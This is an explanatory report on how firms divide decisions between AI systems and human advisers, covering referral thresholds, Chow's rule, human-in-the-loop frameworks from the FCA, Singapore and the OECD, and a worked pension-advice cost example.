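# Dividing decisions between AI recommenders and human deciders, and setting referral thresholds

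## Three ways to divide decisions between an AI and a person

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to judge individual cases, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray. They can divide these decisions between the AI and a person in three main ways. In a recommender arrangement, the AI proposes a decision in each case and a person makes the final decision. Under referral, the AI decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Under full automation, the AI decides every case, and people at most monitor the results or hear complaints.

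Financial advice shows what is at stake. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. Many of the others would benefit from advice but go without, mostly because of its cost. This shortfall is known as the advice gap. Software that needs little or no adviser time could reach these people, but it could also give thousands of people the same bad advice about their retirement.

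### One request for pension advice

A hypothetical 58-year-old customer asks a firm whether to merge two old workplace pensions into a newer plan. One of the old pensions guarantees, in its small print, a generous fixed rate for turning savings into an income for life. The customer would lose that guarantee by moving the money.

In a recommender arrangement, the AI collects the documents, extracts the charges and terms, compares the plans and drafts a recommendation to merge them. A human adviser reads the draft, may call the customer, and then adopts, changes or rejects it. The customer accepts or declines the adviser's recommendation, and if the customer accepts, the firm's systems carry out the transfer. If the AI missed the guarantee, the adviser is well placed to notice, as long as they check the original policy and not just the AI's summary.

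Referral begins with the same collecting and drafting. The AI then attaches a confidence score to its draft, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. If the firm refers anything below 90%, a draft that scores 96% goes to the customer without an adviser seeing it. A draft that scores 70%, perhaps because the page with the guarantee scanned badly, goes to an adviser, who decides what to recommend. The worry is that the AI could overlook the guarantee and still score its draft at 96%.

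Under full automation, the customer gets the AI's recommendation whatever its score, and the transfer starts once the customer agrees. Staff see totals for customers advised to merge, complaints, and the findings of a monthly sample. A customer who loses the guarantee may not find out until years later, if at all.

In all three versions the customer still has to say yes, so the firm is dividing the decision about what to recommend. With a loan application, by contrast, the firm's answer settles the matter without the applicant's approval.

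### Scores, thresholds and referral rates

The 90% line in the example is the referral threshold, the confidence level below which the AI refers a case. The referral rate is the share of all cases that the AI refers. (Technical papers also call referral deferral, rejection, abstention or escalation.)

Raising the threshold raises the referral rate. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests a month and 150 of the drafts score below its threshold of 90%. The referral rate is then 15%, and if an adviser can handle 50 cases a month, the firm needs three advisers. If raising the threshold to 95% refers another 250 drafts, the rate climbs to 40% and the firm needs eight advisers. A firm with only three advisers has therefore in effect already chosen its threshold. A threshold that no draft can reach sends every case to a person, which amounts to a recommender arrangement if the adviser still sees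 the AI's draft. A threshold of zero is full automation. The best threshold between these extremes depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much a person's time costs.

All of this assumes that the system's confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match its accuracy. About 90% of the answers given 90% confidence should be right. If only 70% are right, the firm in the example is sending out far more bad recommendations than it believes.

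Referral can depend on more than the AI's confidence. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) summarises the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice, which include a firm that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability. Its chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need a human adviser. A recently widowed customer, for example, might need to talk to a person even if the AI is right about their pension. A firm can also adopt referral by default, under which a case goes to a person unless it meets stated conditions for automatic handling. Cases nobody foresaw then go to an adviser instead of being handled without human review.

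### Approval, supervision and review

"Human oversight" can mean different things depending on when a person gets involved. Mills lists three possibilities for firms: people can approve an action beforehand, supervise a process while it runs, or review by exception, looking only at the cases that stand out.

With approval, the pension money stays where it is until somebody agrees to the transfer. With supervision, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it, which helps only if there is time to step in. A pension transfer usually takes days or weeks, so a supervisor has a real chance to stop it, but a securities trade may be over in a fraction of a second. Review afterwards comes too late for the customer whose money has already moved, unless the firm can reverse the transfer or pay compensation. It mainly helps later customers, because a reviewer who finds a missed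 guarantee can have the system corrected.

A fully automated system sends out recommendations without a person approving each one first, though people can still supervise the system and review its recommendations later. Mills expects retail finance to settle on a mixture, with more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for actions that are high-value or matter a lot to the customer.

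### When the human is the customer

So far the human decider has been a professional, but the decider can also be a customer who taps "confirm" on a plan that an AI has prepared. The operator of such a system can truthfully claim that a human approves every action.

The two kinds of approval protect against different mistakes. An adviser has seen many pensions, knows that older ones sometimes carry guarantees, and works for a firm that must answer for the advice. The customer knows things the adviser doesn't, such as an illness or a plan to retire early, and can spot a wrong fact about their own life. But the customer came for help because they could not judge the pension alone, so asking them to check the AI's reading of a guarantee adds very little protection.

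The customer's legal position may be weaker too. The FCA's Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information, without an individual recommendation, currently fall outside UK regulation, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In the consumer research for the Mills Review, about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Customers who act on what such a tool tells them mostly bear any loss themselves, yet only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse, according to FCA figures in The Paypers.

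### Levels, loops and roles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and its ten levels of automation became the standard scale. At the bottom, the human does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then suggests a single one. Two levels in the middle are easy to confuse. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human stops it in time. If an adviser who oversees a transfer is out all afternoon, the transfer waits at the first of these levels but goes through at the second. Higher still, the computer acts first and tells the human afterwards, or only on request, and at the top it needs no human at all.

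A single number doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The firm in the pension example might automate the gathering and analysis almost completely, leave the choice to an adviser, and automate the transfer. The three researchers also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an adviser who now reads summaries of policies instead of the policies themselves has a different job and may not do it as well.

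Policy documents tend to describe this division in terms of a "loop". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and a person must act before anything happens. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control when something unexpected occurs. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides without human involvement. Under the framework, organisations should choose among these by weighing how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, and whether anyone can undo it. The framework also includes the principle that AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's interests, well-being and safety come first in its design and use. This standard concerns how people fare and does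 not by itself require a person to decide each case.

The most recent scale for finance is the autonomy spectrum in the Mills Review of July 2026. Mills adapted it from a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues on AI agents, which are systems that answer questions and also carry out tasks with software tools. The spectrum lists five roles for the human.

| Human's role | What happens | Example in the Review | Nearest arrangement |
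|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses the AI as a tool | Summarising product terms | None: the person does the work |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Comparing savings products with the user's input | A loose recommender arrangement |
| Consultant | The AI compares options and recommends | Building a plan to switch products and asking for preferences | Depends on the reading |
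| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions; the person authorises them or their key steps | Preparing a transfer for approval | Recommender arrangement, at the steps that need approval |
| Observer | The AI acts continuously within agreed limits; the person monitors | Carrying out approved actions and logging them | Full automation |

The consultant row is ambiguous because Mills describes the role in two ways. In the executive summary, the AI recommends "while the human decides", which makes the AI a recommender. In the chapter on the spectrum, the AI leads and the human only "gives guidance", and in a later passage the system carries out tasks and asks for guidance when it needs to. Under this second description, the AI consults the person but may well make the final choice itself. Two firms could both report that their staff act as consultants, even if staff make every decision at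 one firm and almost none at the other.

Referral doesn't fit naturally on any of these scales, because they rate a whole system or one function of it, whereas referral sorts individual cases. For example, the adviser is at most an observer on the draft that scored 96% but makes the decision on the one that scored 70%.

### How UK financial firms divide decisions now

The best recent evidence on current practice is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

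At these firms, agents usually recommend and people decide, at least on paper. 80% of firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that carry out actions within set rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. (A firm could report more than one kind.) Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The survey cannot show how closely anyone reads the recommendations.

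The results also describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500 notes, and changes in the respondents and questions make them difficult to compare with the 2024 edition. The percentages count firms, not decisions, so a small broker with one agent counts as much as a large bank with hundreds. That matters because the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The published categories also don't isolate referral as defined here. The 22% with approval for "certain actions" come closest, but in that category cases go to a person because of the type of action, and the AI's doubt about its answer may play no part.

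Other surveys report much more autonomy. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. In December, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reported that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, based on a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap. An agent that updates records within fixed rules has autonomy of a sort, but would not count as broadly autonomous in the Bank's survey. EY also asked about many industries, and it sells advice on the subject. The Bank's figures are the better guide to UK finance, though they give little indication of how long firms will remain cautious.

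### Where the three positions part

Firms are unsure that today's arrangement will last. At the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025, some participants thought that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems may do, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

The case for having a person in every decision depends largely on whether people catch the AI's mistakes. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. An adviser who approves every draft adds cost without adding safety. Referral works only if the AI's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong; otherwise the missed guarantee, at 96% confidence, is never referred. The adviser must also do better than the AI on the referred cases,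 which are likely to be the hard ones. Supporters of full automation can accept that the AI will sometimes fail badly, but they have to show that its advice is good enough overall, compared both with what advisers actually deliver and with having no advice, as most people do now. Another question is who is responsible when the guarantee is lost: the adviser who signed, the firm that set the threshold, or the customer who tapped "confirm".

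## The case for a human decision every time

Some people would keep an adviser on every pension case, however confident the AI is, and error is not their only worry. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traced this view to anxiety about a shift of power. Public bodies rely on machine-learning tools in decisions about welfare, jobs and bail, and many people fear that human agency is disappearing from those decisions. In its strongest form, the view is that anyone with a lot to lose has a claim to another person's judgement, even if a machine would be right slightly more often.

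Governments have widely adopted a milder version, a right to have a person with final authority review important AI decisions, such as those on housing loans. The AI can still decide first. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union (EU), the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters of this right. Under the US version, a 2022 White House blueprint, people could opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). Huq found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Its standing as a human right is also unsettled, and Shany (2023) assessed the possible justifications for it against those that supported earlier additions to human rights law.

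### Four arguments for a human decider

One argument is that a person can answer for a decision. A customer who loses a pension guarantee can ask the adviser why they signed the recommendation, and the firm can discipline the adviser. The firm can also withdraw a faulty model, but the model has no job or reputation to lose. Advisers who know they may have to explain themselves have a reason to open the original policy before signing. The argument is much weaker if the adviser had no real chance of spotting the error. If managers allow four minutes a case, for example, the adviser who signs takes the blame for a time limit the managers set.

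A person can also weigh facts that the system never received. X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, trains its users to expect such gaps, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). X0PA's agents can misread an unusual career path, and its interview agents may miss something about how a candidate communicates, so recruiters and hiring managers keep the decisions on shortlisting and final selection. In the pension case, an adviser who phones the 58-year-old may learn of an illness that makes an income for life worth much less. An AI could ask about health too, so the adviser's advantage is mainly in noticing things that nobody thought to put on the list of questions. That advantage depends on phoning the client, because an adviser who reads only the AI's summary knows less about the case than the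 AI does.

The third argument is that people need to be able to object to a decision. PDPC suggests giving people refused a loan explanations such as that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. That is useful, but an applicant whose file includes somebody else's debt needs someone who will listen and can change the result. A person can also accept reasons that the form doesn't allow for. This is mostly an argument for a human on appeal, since applicants whom the AI approves have nothing to appeal against. It supports a human at the start only where people cannot tell that something has gone wrong, as with the pension customer, who doesn't know about the guarantee and so would not appeal over it.

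Finally, some choices depend on values, and better prediction would not settle them. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts that merging the pensions would probably leave the customer with more money, while keeping the guarantee would make their income certain. Which is better depends on how much they fear running short and whether they want to leave money to their children. Supporters of this position think people should make such choices. In financial advice, though, the customer's values are the ones that count. An adviser is no better than a machine if they apply their own preferences instead of helping the customer work out what they want.

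People make other value choices once for a whole system. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory reporting software to financial institutions, generally tunes its model to err towards false alarms rather than missed problems. Some of its users wanted the opposite, so Suade lets people adjust the balance, according to PDPC. Whoever sets that balance makes a value judgement that affects every later case, without deciding any of them individually.

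### Deciding a case and answering for it

The claim that a person must decide each case is stronger than the claim that a person must be answerable for the result. A newspaper editor answers for a crossword they never checked, and an executive could similarly answer for pension recommendations that no adviser saw.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes those who deploy or operate AI accountable for its proper functioning, but does not call for a person to decide each case. They should also keep track of data, processes and decisions, so that others can analyse what the system did.

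The weaker claim is a formality unless somebody has the power to suspend the system, records show what happened, and there is money to compensate customers. A fully automated service could meet all these conditions, but nobody would have considered the customer's case before the decision. That may matter little to a pension customer who gets full compensation, but it matters more to someone refused bail, because money afterwards is a poor substitute for a hearing.

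Responsibility is also harder to assign than when one adviser signs one letter. IMDA warns that AI agents can spread it across many people inside and outside a firm. The accounting firm PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides it among four groups for a system that drafts internal reports. A named owner answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain and monitor the system, and the users check and approve each draft. An error could begin with any of them, so blaming only the person who approved the draft would often miss the cause.

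### What "human-centric" means

Supporters of human decisions often appeal to the idea that AI should be human-centric, but the main governance texts use the term in different ways.

Singapore's 2020 framework has two guiding principles. The first is that organisations should make AI-assisted decisions through an explainable, transparent and fair process. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) concedes that nobody can achieve this perfectly and tells organisations to get as close as they can. The second is that AI should be human-centric, a standard a system can meet by leaving people better off.

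The EU's version of the case begins with human dignity. An expert group set up by the European Commission wrote *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Wójcik quotes the group's view that a human being has "a unique and inalienable moral status". On that view, a system could wrong somebody by treating them as a mere data point, even if its decision was correct. One of the guidelines' seven principles is human agency and oversight. The EU AI Act is binding law, but it recalls all seven as non-binding principles. Wójcik also cites a more practical sense of human-centric AI, as technology that enhances human performance. PDPC similarly describes AI as a way to amplify human capabilities.

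The OECD lists dignity and personal autonomy among its human-centred values, alongside privacy, fairness and labour rights. It also calls for a capacity for human agency and oversight that suits the context, and says people harmed by an AI output should get enough information to challenge it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly.

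The differences would matter for a pension AI that gave better advice than most human advisers. Under Singapore's second principle, the improvement in customers' finances would count heavily in the AI's favour. Under the EU guidelines, the firm would still have to consider whether customers kept control and whether it treated them with respect. Under the OECD principles, the firm would need a way for customers to challenge the advice and for staff to stop the system. None of the three requires a human decision in every case for a system to be human-centric. A firm that keeps an adviser on every case needs another reason, such as the size of the possible harm.

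### Singapore's method for choosing

To weigh that harm under PDPC's 2020 framework, an organisation first states what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and compares that with the risks. It then defines harm for its own setting, since a wrong diagnosis in a hospital is very different from a bad suggestion in a clothes shop.

Next, the organisation rates the probability and severity of the harm as high or low, which gives a matrix with four cells. PDPC does not assign a fixed level of human involvement to any cell, so the organisation still has to use judgement. It can also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, whether the person affected can get redress, and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed trading, for example, PDPC considers it unfeasible to have a person approve each decision.

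The organisation then decides whether a human should be in, over or out of the loop. It should record its reasons and repeat the assessment regularly, because risks and social norms change. For safety-critical systems, PDPC adds that a person should be able to take control or else shut the system down safely.

Two companies in the framework made opposite choices about human review. Grab, a ride-hailing company, matches drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each match, Grab would need over 800 people reviewing at any moment, and a poor match seldom hurts anyone. It therefore keeps humans out of the loop and reviews the model's performance instead. Suade keeps a human in the loop for its software's results because users face significant costs if the software misreads a regulation, and because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge.

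The table compares PDPC's own example, an online shop that recommends food, with the pension transfer and a bank's alert about a suspicious card payment.

| Step | Food recommendation | Pension transfer | Fraud alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | The product doesn't suit the customer | The customer loses a guaranteed income | The bank blocks an honest payment or lets a theft through |
| Probability | Low or high, depending on the AI | Perhaps low, but hard to measure | High for false alarms |
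| Severity | Low | High | Usually low for a short hold; high for a large theft or a closed account |
| Reversibility | Easy: buy something else | Poor once the guarantee has gone | Good for a hold; poor for stolen money |
| Feasibility of human approval | Poor value at this scale | Good: transfers take days or weeks | Poor within seconds; good for later steps |
| Level | Out of the loop | In the loop | Out of the loop for the hold; in the loop before closing an account |

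When the AI raises a fraud alert, the bank can let it place a brief hold on the payment and have a person decide on anything more lasting. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that the AI flags 90 of those along with 1% of the honest payments. It then raises 1,089 alerts, of which 999 are false. If the bank closed accounts on an alert alone, it would punish about eleven honest customers for every thief it stopped. A brief hold does much less damage, and a person would usually be too slow to approve it in time.

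For the pension, severity and reversibility matter more than probability. If the guarantee turns £50,000 of savings into £5,000 a year, and the customer could get only £3,500 elsewhere, losing it costs them £30,000 over 20 years. Customers with such a guarantee bear the whole loss, even if few old pensions carry one, and checking costs little by comparison.

### When the customer can decline

In the food example, PDPC rates severity as low because customers ultimately decide whether to buy. If that reasoning applied generally, a firm could rate almost any recommendation as low in severity and remove the adviser, even for pensions, since the pension customer also has to agree.

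The reasoning mixes up the probability of harm with its severity, which the matrix is supposed to keep separate. Being able to decline makes a bad recommendation less likely to do harm, but it doesn't reduce the harm once the customer has accepted. A wrong food recommendation is minor because the food is cheap and the customer can buy something else next week.

Being able to decline also protects people only if they can recognise a bad recommendation. Shoppers know what they like, and someone with a nut allergy knows to read the label. But the pension customer has no reason to refuse a tidy comparison of charges that leaves out the guarantee, so the reasoning fails for the pension even though the customer really does consent.

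PDPC itself calls the example a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases. It also warns that some risks appear only at group level, such as when a popular algorithm leads many investors to buy the same shares. Pension advice carries a similar risk. An AI that misreads one insurer's standard wording could repeat the mistake for every customer with that policy, even though each could decline the advice.

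### Checkpoints for AI agents

The 2020 framework treats reversibility as an extra consideration, in a footnote. Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, makes it a main risk factor because agents can make payments and change records as well as give advice. The digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), stressed that humans remain "ultimately accountable". But IMDA, which wrote the framework, considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do "impractical at scale" and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints instead.

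Checkpoints belong before high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, including approval for purchases above a certain amount. In the pension case, the AI could collect documents and compare charges without approval. It would need approval before sending the recommendation, because IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, and again before starting the transfer.

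IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and clear, without pages of logs, and that reviewers may do better to edit a complex plan than simply accept or reject it. In a May 2026 revision, IMDA added that firms can require a written justification for high-risk approvals, and that an action should not go ahead if the human supervisor is unreachable. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the AI and how quickly they respond, as possible signs of rubber-stamping. But a low rate of overruling could also mean that the AI is usually right.

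The same revision describes actions as hard to reverse if they create further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. A pension transfer fits that description, even if the firm could in theory send the money back.

Dayos, an automation company and another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. About 60% are simple, such as password resets. The AI handles these with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the AI diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes, without the AI. The user's confirmation is a real check on a password reset, because the user finds out at once whether the new password works.

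The Singaporean bank OCBC has kept more human control. Its private banking arm uses agents to read tax filings and company reports and draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents make no decisions about credit, risk or accepting a client, and designated reviewers approve the final memo. These are the companies' own accounts, and IMDA gives no error rates for either, so we can tell that the arrangements are workable but not how many mistakes people catch.

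### Cost, delay and the people who go without

Having a person decide every case is expensive. The firm with 1,000 pension requests a month needed three advisers when the AI referred 15% of them. At 50 cases per adviser, it would need 20 advisers to decide them all. If each adviser costs the firm £6,000 a month, the adviser cost per request would rise from £18 to £120.

People who hold this view reply that the AI also makes advisers faster. If it does the collecting and drafting, an adviser might handle 150 cases a month, so seven advisers would be enough, at £42 per request. This is a good reply as long as advisers save the time on typing and chasing documents. If they save it by no longer opening the original policies, the firm is saving money by dropping the check that would have found the guarantee.

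The delay objection is decisive for some decisions and weak for others. Grab's passengers cannot wait for a reviewer, and a bank has only seconds to stop a suspicious payment. People who want a human to decide every time can concede such cases, particularly where somebody can undo the action later. They can add that waiting a few days does little harm in a pension transfer that already takes weeks, and may give the customer time to mention something important.

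Requiring a human decision every time is harder to defend for people who get no advice. Most UK consumers don't use an adviser, and a rule that keeps the price of advice high will leave many of them without one. The rule's supporters can point out that bad advice may be worse than none, since a customer who never asks about merging their pensions keeps any guarantee that merging would have lost. But another customer who never asks may go on paying high charges in a poor plan for decades. Supporters need evidence that protecting the first customer justifies the harm to the second.

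Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, makes the more basic objection that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He argues that a human in the loop is no longer enough by itself, and that the law should foster human agency by other means. Defenders can answer that they never had in mind a rushed reviewer with no power to change the outcome, and that firms should give reviewers the time, information and authority to do the job. That would bring back much of the cost the AI was supposed to save, and would be worthwhile only if these better-equipped reviewers do catch the AI's mistakes.

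Most people who call for a human decision every time still limit the demand. The White House blueprint qualifies it with "where appropriate", and the right that governments have endorsed covers only important decisions. Anyone who accepts such a limit needs a way to tell which cases a person must see.

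## The case for referring only doubtful cases, and how the threshold is set

Supporters of referral would send advisers the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong, because advisers are scarce and expensive. An adviser's review improves a recommendation only if the AI's draft was wrong and the adviser corrects it. Reviewing a sound draft takes just as long and, at best, leaves the customer no worse off.

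Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) made a general version of this argument in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. Automating a task includes choosing which cases the algorithm gets, though people tend to just compare the algorithm with an expert over the whole task. An AI that is worse than advisers overall may still be better on simple pensions. In Raghu and colleagues' work on medical AI, even basic methods of choosing the cases improved performance.

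*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also provides some experimental support. It used an online fact-checking experiment to estimate the best division of labour, which was to automate the claims on which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the claims this way. Advising on a pension is very different from checking a claim online, though, and the gain there could be much larger or smaller.

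### Referral by default and automation by default

Under referral by default, a person decides each case unless it qualifies for automatic handling. Under automation by default, the AI handles each case unless something flags it. If every case has a score and the threshold is the only condition, the two rules sort cases identically. They can differ when something goes wrong. For example, a case whose score is missing goes to a person under referral by default, but stays with the AI under automation by default unless something else flags it.

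If the scoring software crashes and a draft arrives without a score, where the draft goes can depend on how the threshold rule is worded. The rules "automate if the score is at least 0.92, otherwise refer" and "refer if the score is below 0.92, otherwise automate" treat every scored draft the same way. But many programming languages mark a missing number with a special value, and any ordinary greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. The first rule therefore sends the unscored draft to an adviser, and the second sends it to the customer.

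An unfamiliar document is harder to deal with, because the AI will usually score it anyway. A 1970s policy with handwritten amendments might get 0.96 from a system that has never processed one. Under automation by default, the firm catches it only if somebody thought to add a flag for handwriting. Under referral by default, the firm might require an insurer whose documents it has tested, legible pages throughout and a high enough score. The old policy fails the first condition, so it is referred even though nobody anticipated handwriting.

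Referral by default lengthens the queue. If the scoring software stays down all day, every request goes to the advisers, who may have time for only a few. The delay is tolerable for pension transfers but not for card payments. Referral by default also depends on the system applying its own conditions correctly, and an AI that misclassifies an unknown insurer as a familiar one will let the case through.

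### Chow's rule

The standard method for setting a threshold comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to read a character. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejection and how its error rate trades off against its rejection rate.

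The rule compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the AI gives its preferred answer, *L* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a referral. If the AI decides, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If a person decides, the cost is *R*. Referral is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *R*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *R*/*L*

The AI should refer any case in which its top probability is below 1 − *t*, where *t* is *R*/*L*. If the loss from a referral is a tenth of the loss from an error, *t* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

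An error in the score matters only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the AI decides either way.

It is easy to set *R* too low by counting only the reviewer's time. People make mistakes too, and those cost as much as the AI's. If a review costs *r* in staff time and the reviewer is right with probability *a*, then *R* = *r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*. Putting this into the rule gives a simple formula:

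threshold = *a* − *r*/*L*

So the threshold equals the person's accuracy, minus the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the same rule as a comparison: the AI refers a case when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. Developers who use learning to defer train a system to make that comparison for each case. The older research on rejection ignored the expert's performance. The formula above falls between these two approaches, since it counts the adviser's errors but assumes equal accuracy on every case, which isn't true of real advisers.

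### A month of advice requests

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests in a month. Its AI scores 600 drafts at 0.98, 250 at 0.93, 100 at 0.85 and 50 at 0.60, and these scores match its accuracy. A wrong recommendation costs the firm and the customer £2,000 in total. A review costs £60, and an adviser is right 95% of the time. For simplicity, the adviser decides each referred case without using the AI's draft.

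A referral then costs £60 plus 5% of £2,000, or £160. That makes *t* 0.08 and the threshold 0.92, so the firm refers the 150 drafts at 0.85 and 0.60.

| AI's confidence | Requests | Expected cost per case if the AI decides | Cost per case if an adviser decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | £40 | £160 | AI |
| 0.93 | 250 | £140 | £160 | AI |
| 0.85 | 100 | £300 | £160 | Adviser |
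| 0.60 | 50 | £800 | £160 | Adviser |

The total is £83,000: £24,000 for the drafts at 0.98, £35,000 for those at 0.93 and £24,000 for the referrals. Full automation would cost £129,000, and having an adviser decide everything would cost £160,000.

| Arrangement | Cases an adviser decides | Expected wrong recommendations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 64.5 | £129,000 |
| Referral below 0.92 | 150 | 37 | £83,000 |
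| Referral below 0.95 | 400 | 32 | £88,000 |
| Adviser decides every case | 1,000 | 50 | £160,000 |

Referral saves £46,000 compared with full automation, and £32,000 of that comes from referring the 50 drafts at 0.60. These drafts make up 5% of the requests but contain 20 of the AI's 64.5 expected errors.

Advisers would do harm on the easiest cases. Of the 600 drafts at 0.98, the AI gets 12 wrong, while advisers working without it would get 30 wrong and add £36,000 in review costs. The harm depends heavily on advisers ignoring the AI. An adviser who reads the draft and corrects only clear mistakes might do better than either alone, if advisers do catch mistakes that way.

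With the table's figures, a firm that left its advisers' errors out of the calculation would divide £60 by £2,000, set the threshold at 0.97 and also refer the 250 drafts at 0.93. Each of those referrals would cost £20 more than it saves, adding £5,000 a month.

Even with the best threshold, 29.5 of the 37 remaining errors are in recommendations that no adviser saw. A customer who loses a guarantee will probably have received one of these, and won't be comforted to know that the firm has minimised its total costs. If poor calibration meant that the drafts at 0.93 confidence were right only 85% of the time, automating them would cost £75,000 instead of £35,000.

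### How the threshold moves with the stakes

If an error costs only £200, the adviser's own errors add £10 to the £60 cost of review, so a referral costs £70. Then *t* is 0.35 and the threshold falls to 0.65, so only the 50 drafts at 0.60 go to an adviser. If an error costs less than about £171, even those aren't worth reviewing.

If each error costs £20,000, a referral costs £1,060, nearly all of it the expected cost of the adviser's mistakes. The threshold rises to about 0.947, and the firm refers 400 cases. Having an adviser decide everything (£1.06 million) is now cheaper than full automation (£1.29 million), but referring just those 400 cases brings the total cost down to £664,000.

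Raising the stakes tenfold, from £2,000 to £20,000, moved the threshold by less than three percentage points. As *L* grows, *r*/*L* shrinks towards zero, and the threshold approaches but never exceeds the adviser's accuracy of 0.95. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states that when only accuracy matters, a case should be referred only if the person's probability of being right is higher than the AI's top probability. If the AI's top probability is higher, a referral gives the case to the less accurate judge, and higher stakes make that mistake more expensive.

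This may surprise people who want a human to decide whenever a customer has a lot to lose. Under Chow's rule, high stakes justify referring a case for a small improvement in accuracy, but there must be some improvement. To justify referring a draft scored at 0.98, supporters of human decisions have to argue that the score is too high, that advisers are more than 95% accurate on such cases, or that a human decision has value apart from being right.

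A mistake about a £3,000 pension usually costs much less than one about a £300,000 pension, so a firm that uses the same threshold for both will refer too many small cases or too few large ones. It can instead estimate *L* for each case and set the threshold accordingly.

### Too few reviewers

The £60 price is accurate only if the firm can always buy one more review at that price. In practice, the firm employs advisers. An adviser who costs £6,000 a month and reviews 100 cases costs £60 a case, but the firm can't easily hire one and a half advisers to review 150.

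With one adviser, the firm can review 100 drafts and should start with those where review saves most. Referring a draft at 0.60 saves £640 and referring one at 0.85 saves £140, so the adviser reviews all 50 drafts at 0.60 and half of those at 0.85. The total cost rises from £83,000 to £90,000, and the threshold in effect drops from 0.92 to 0.85.

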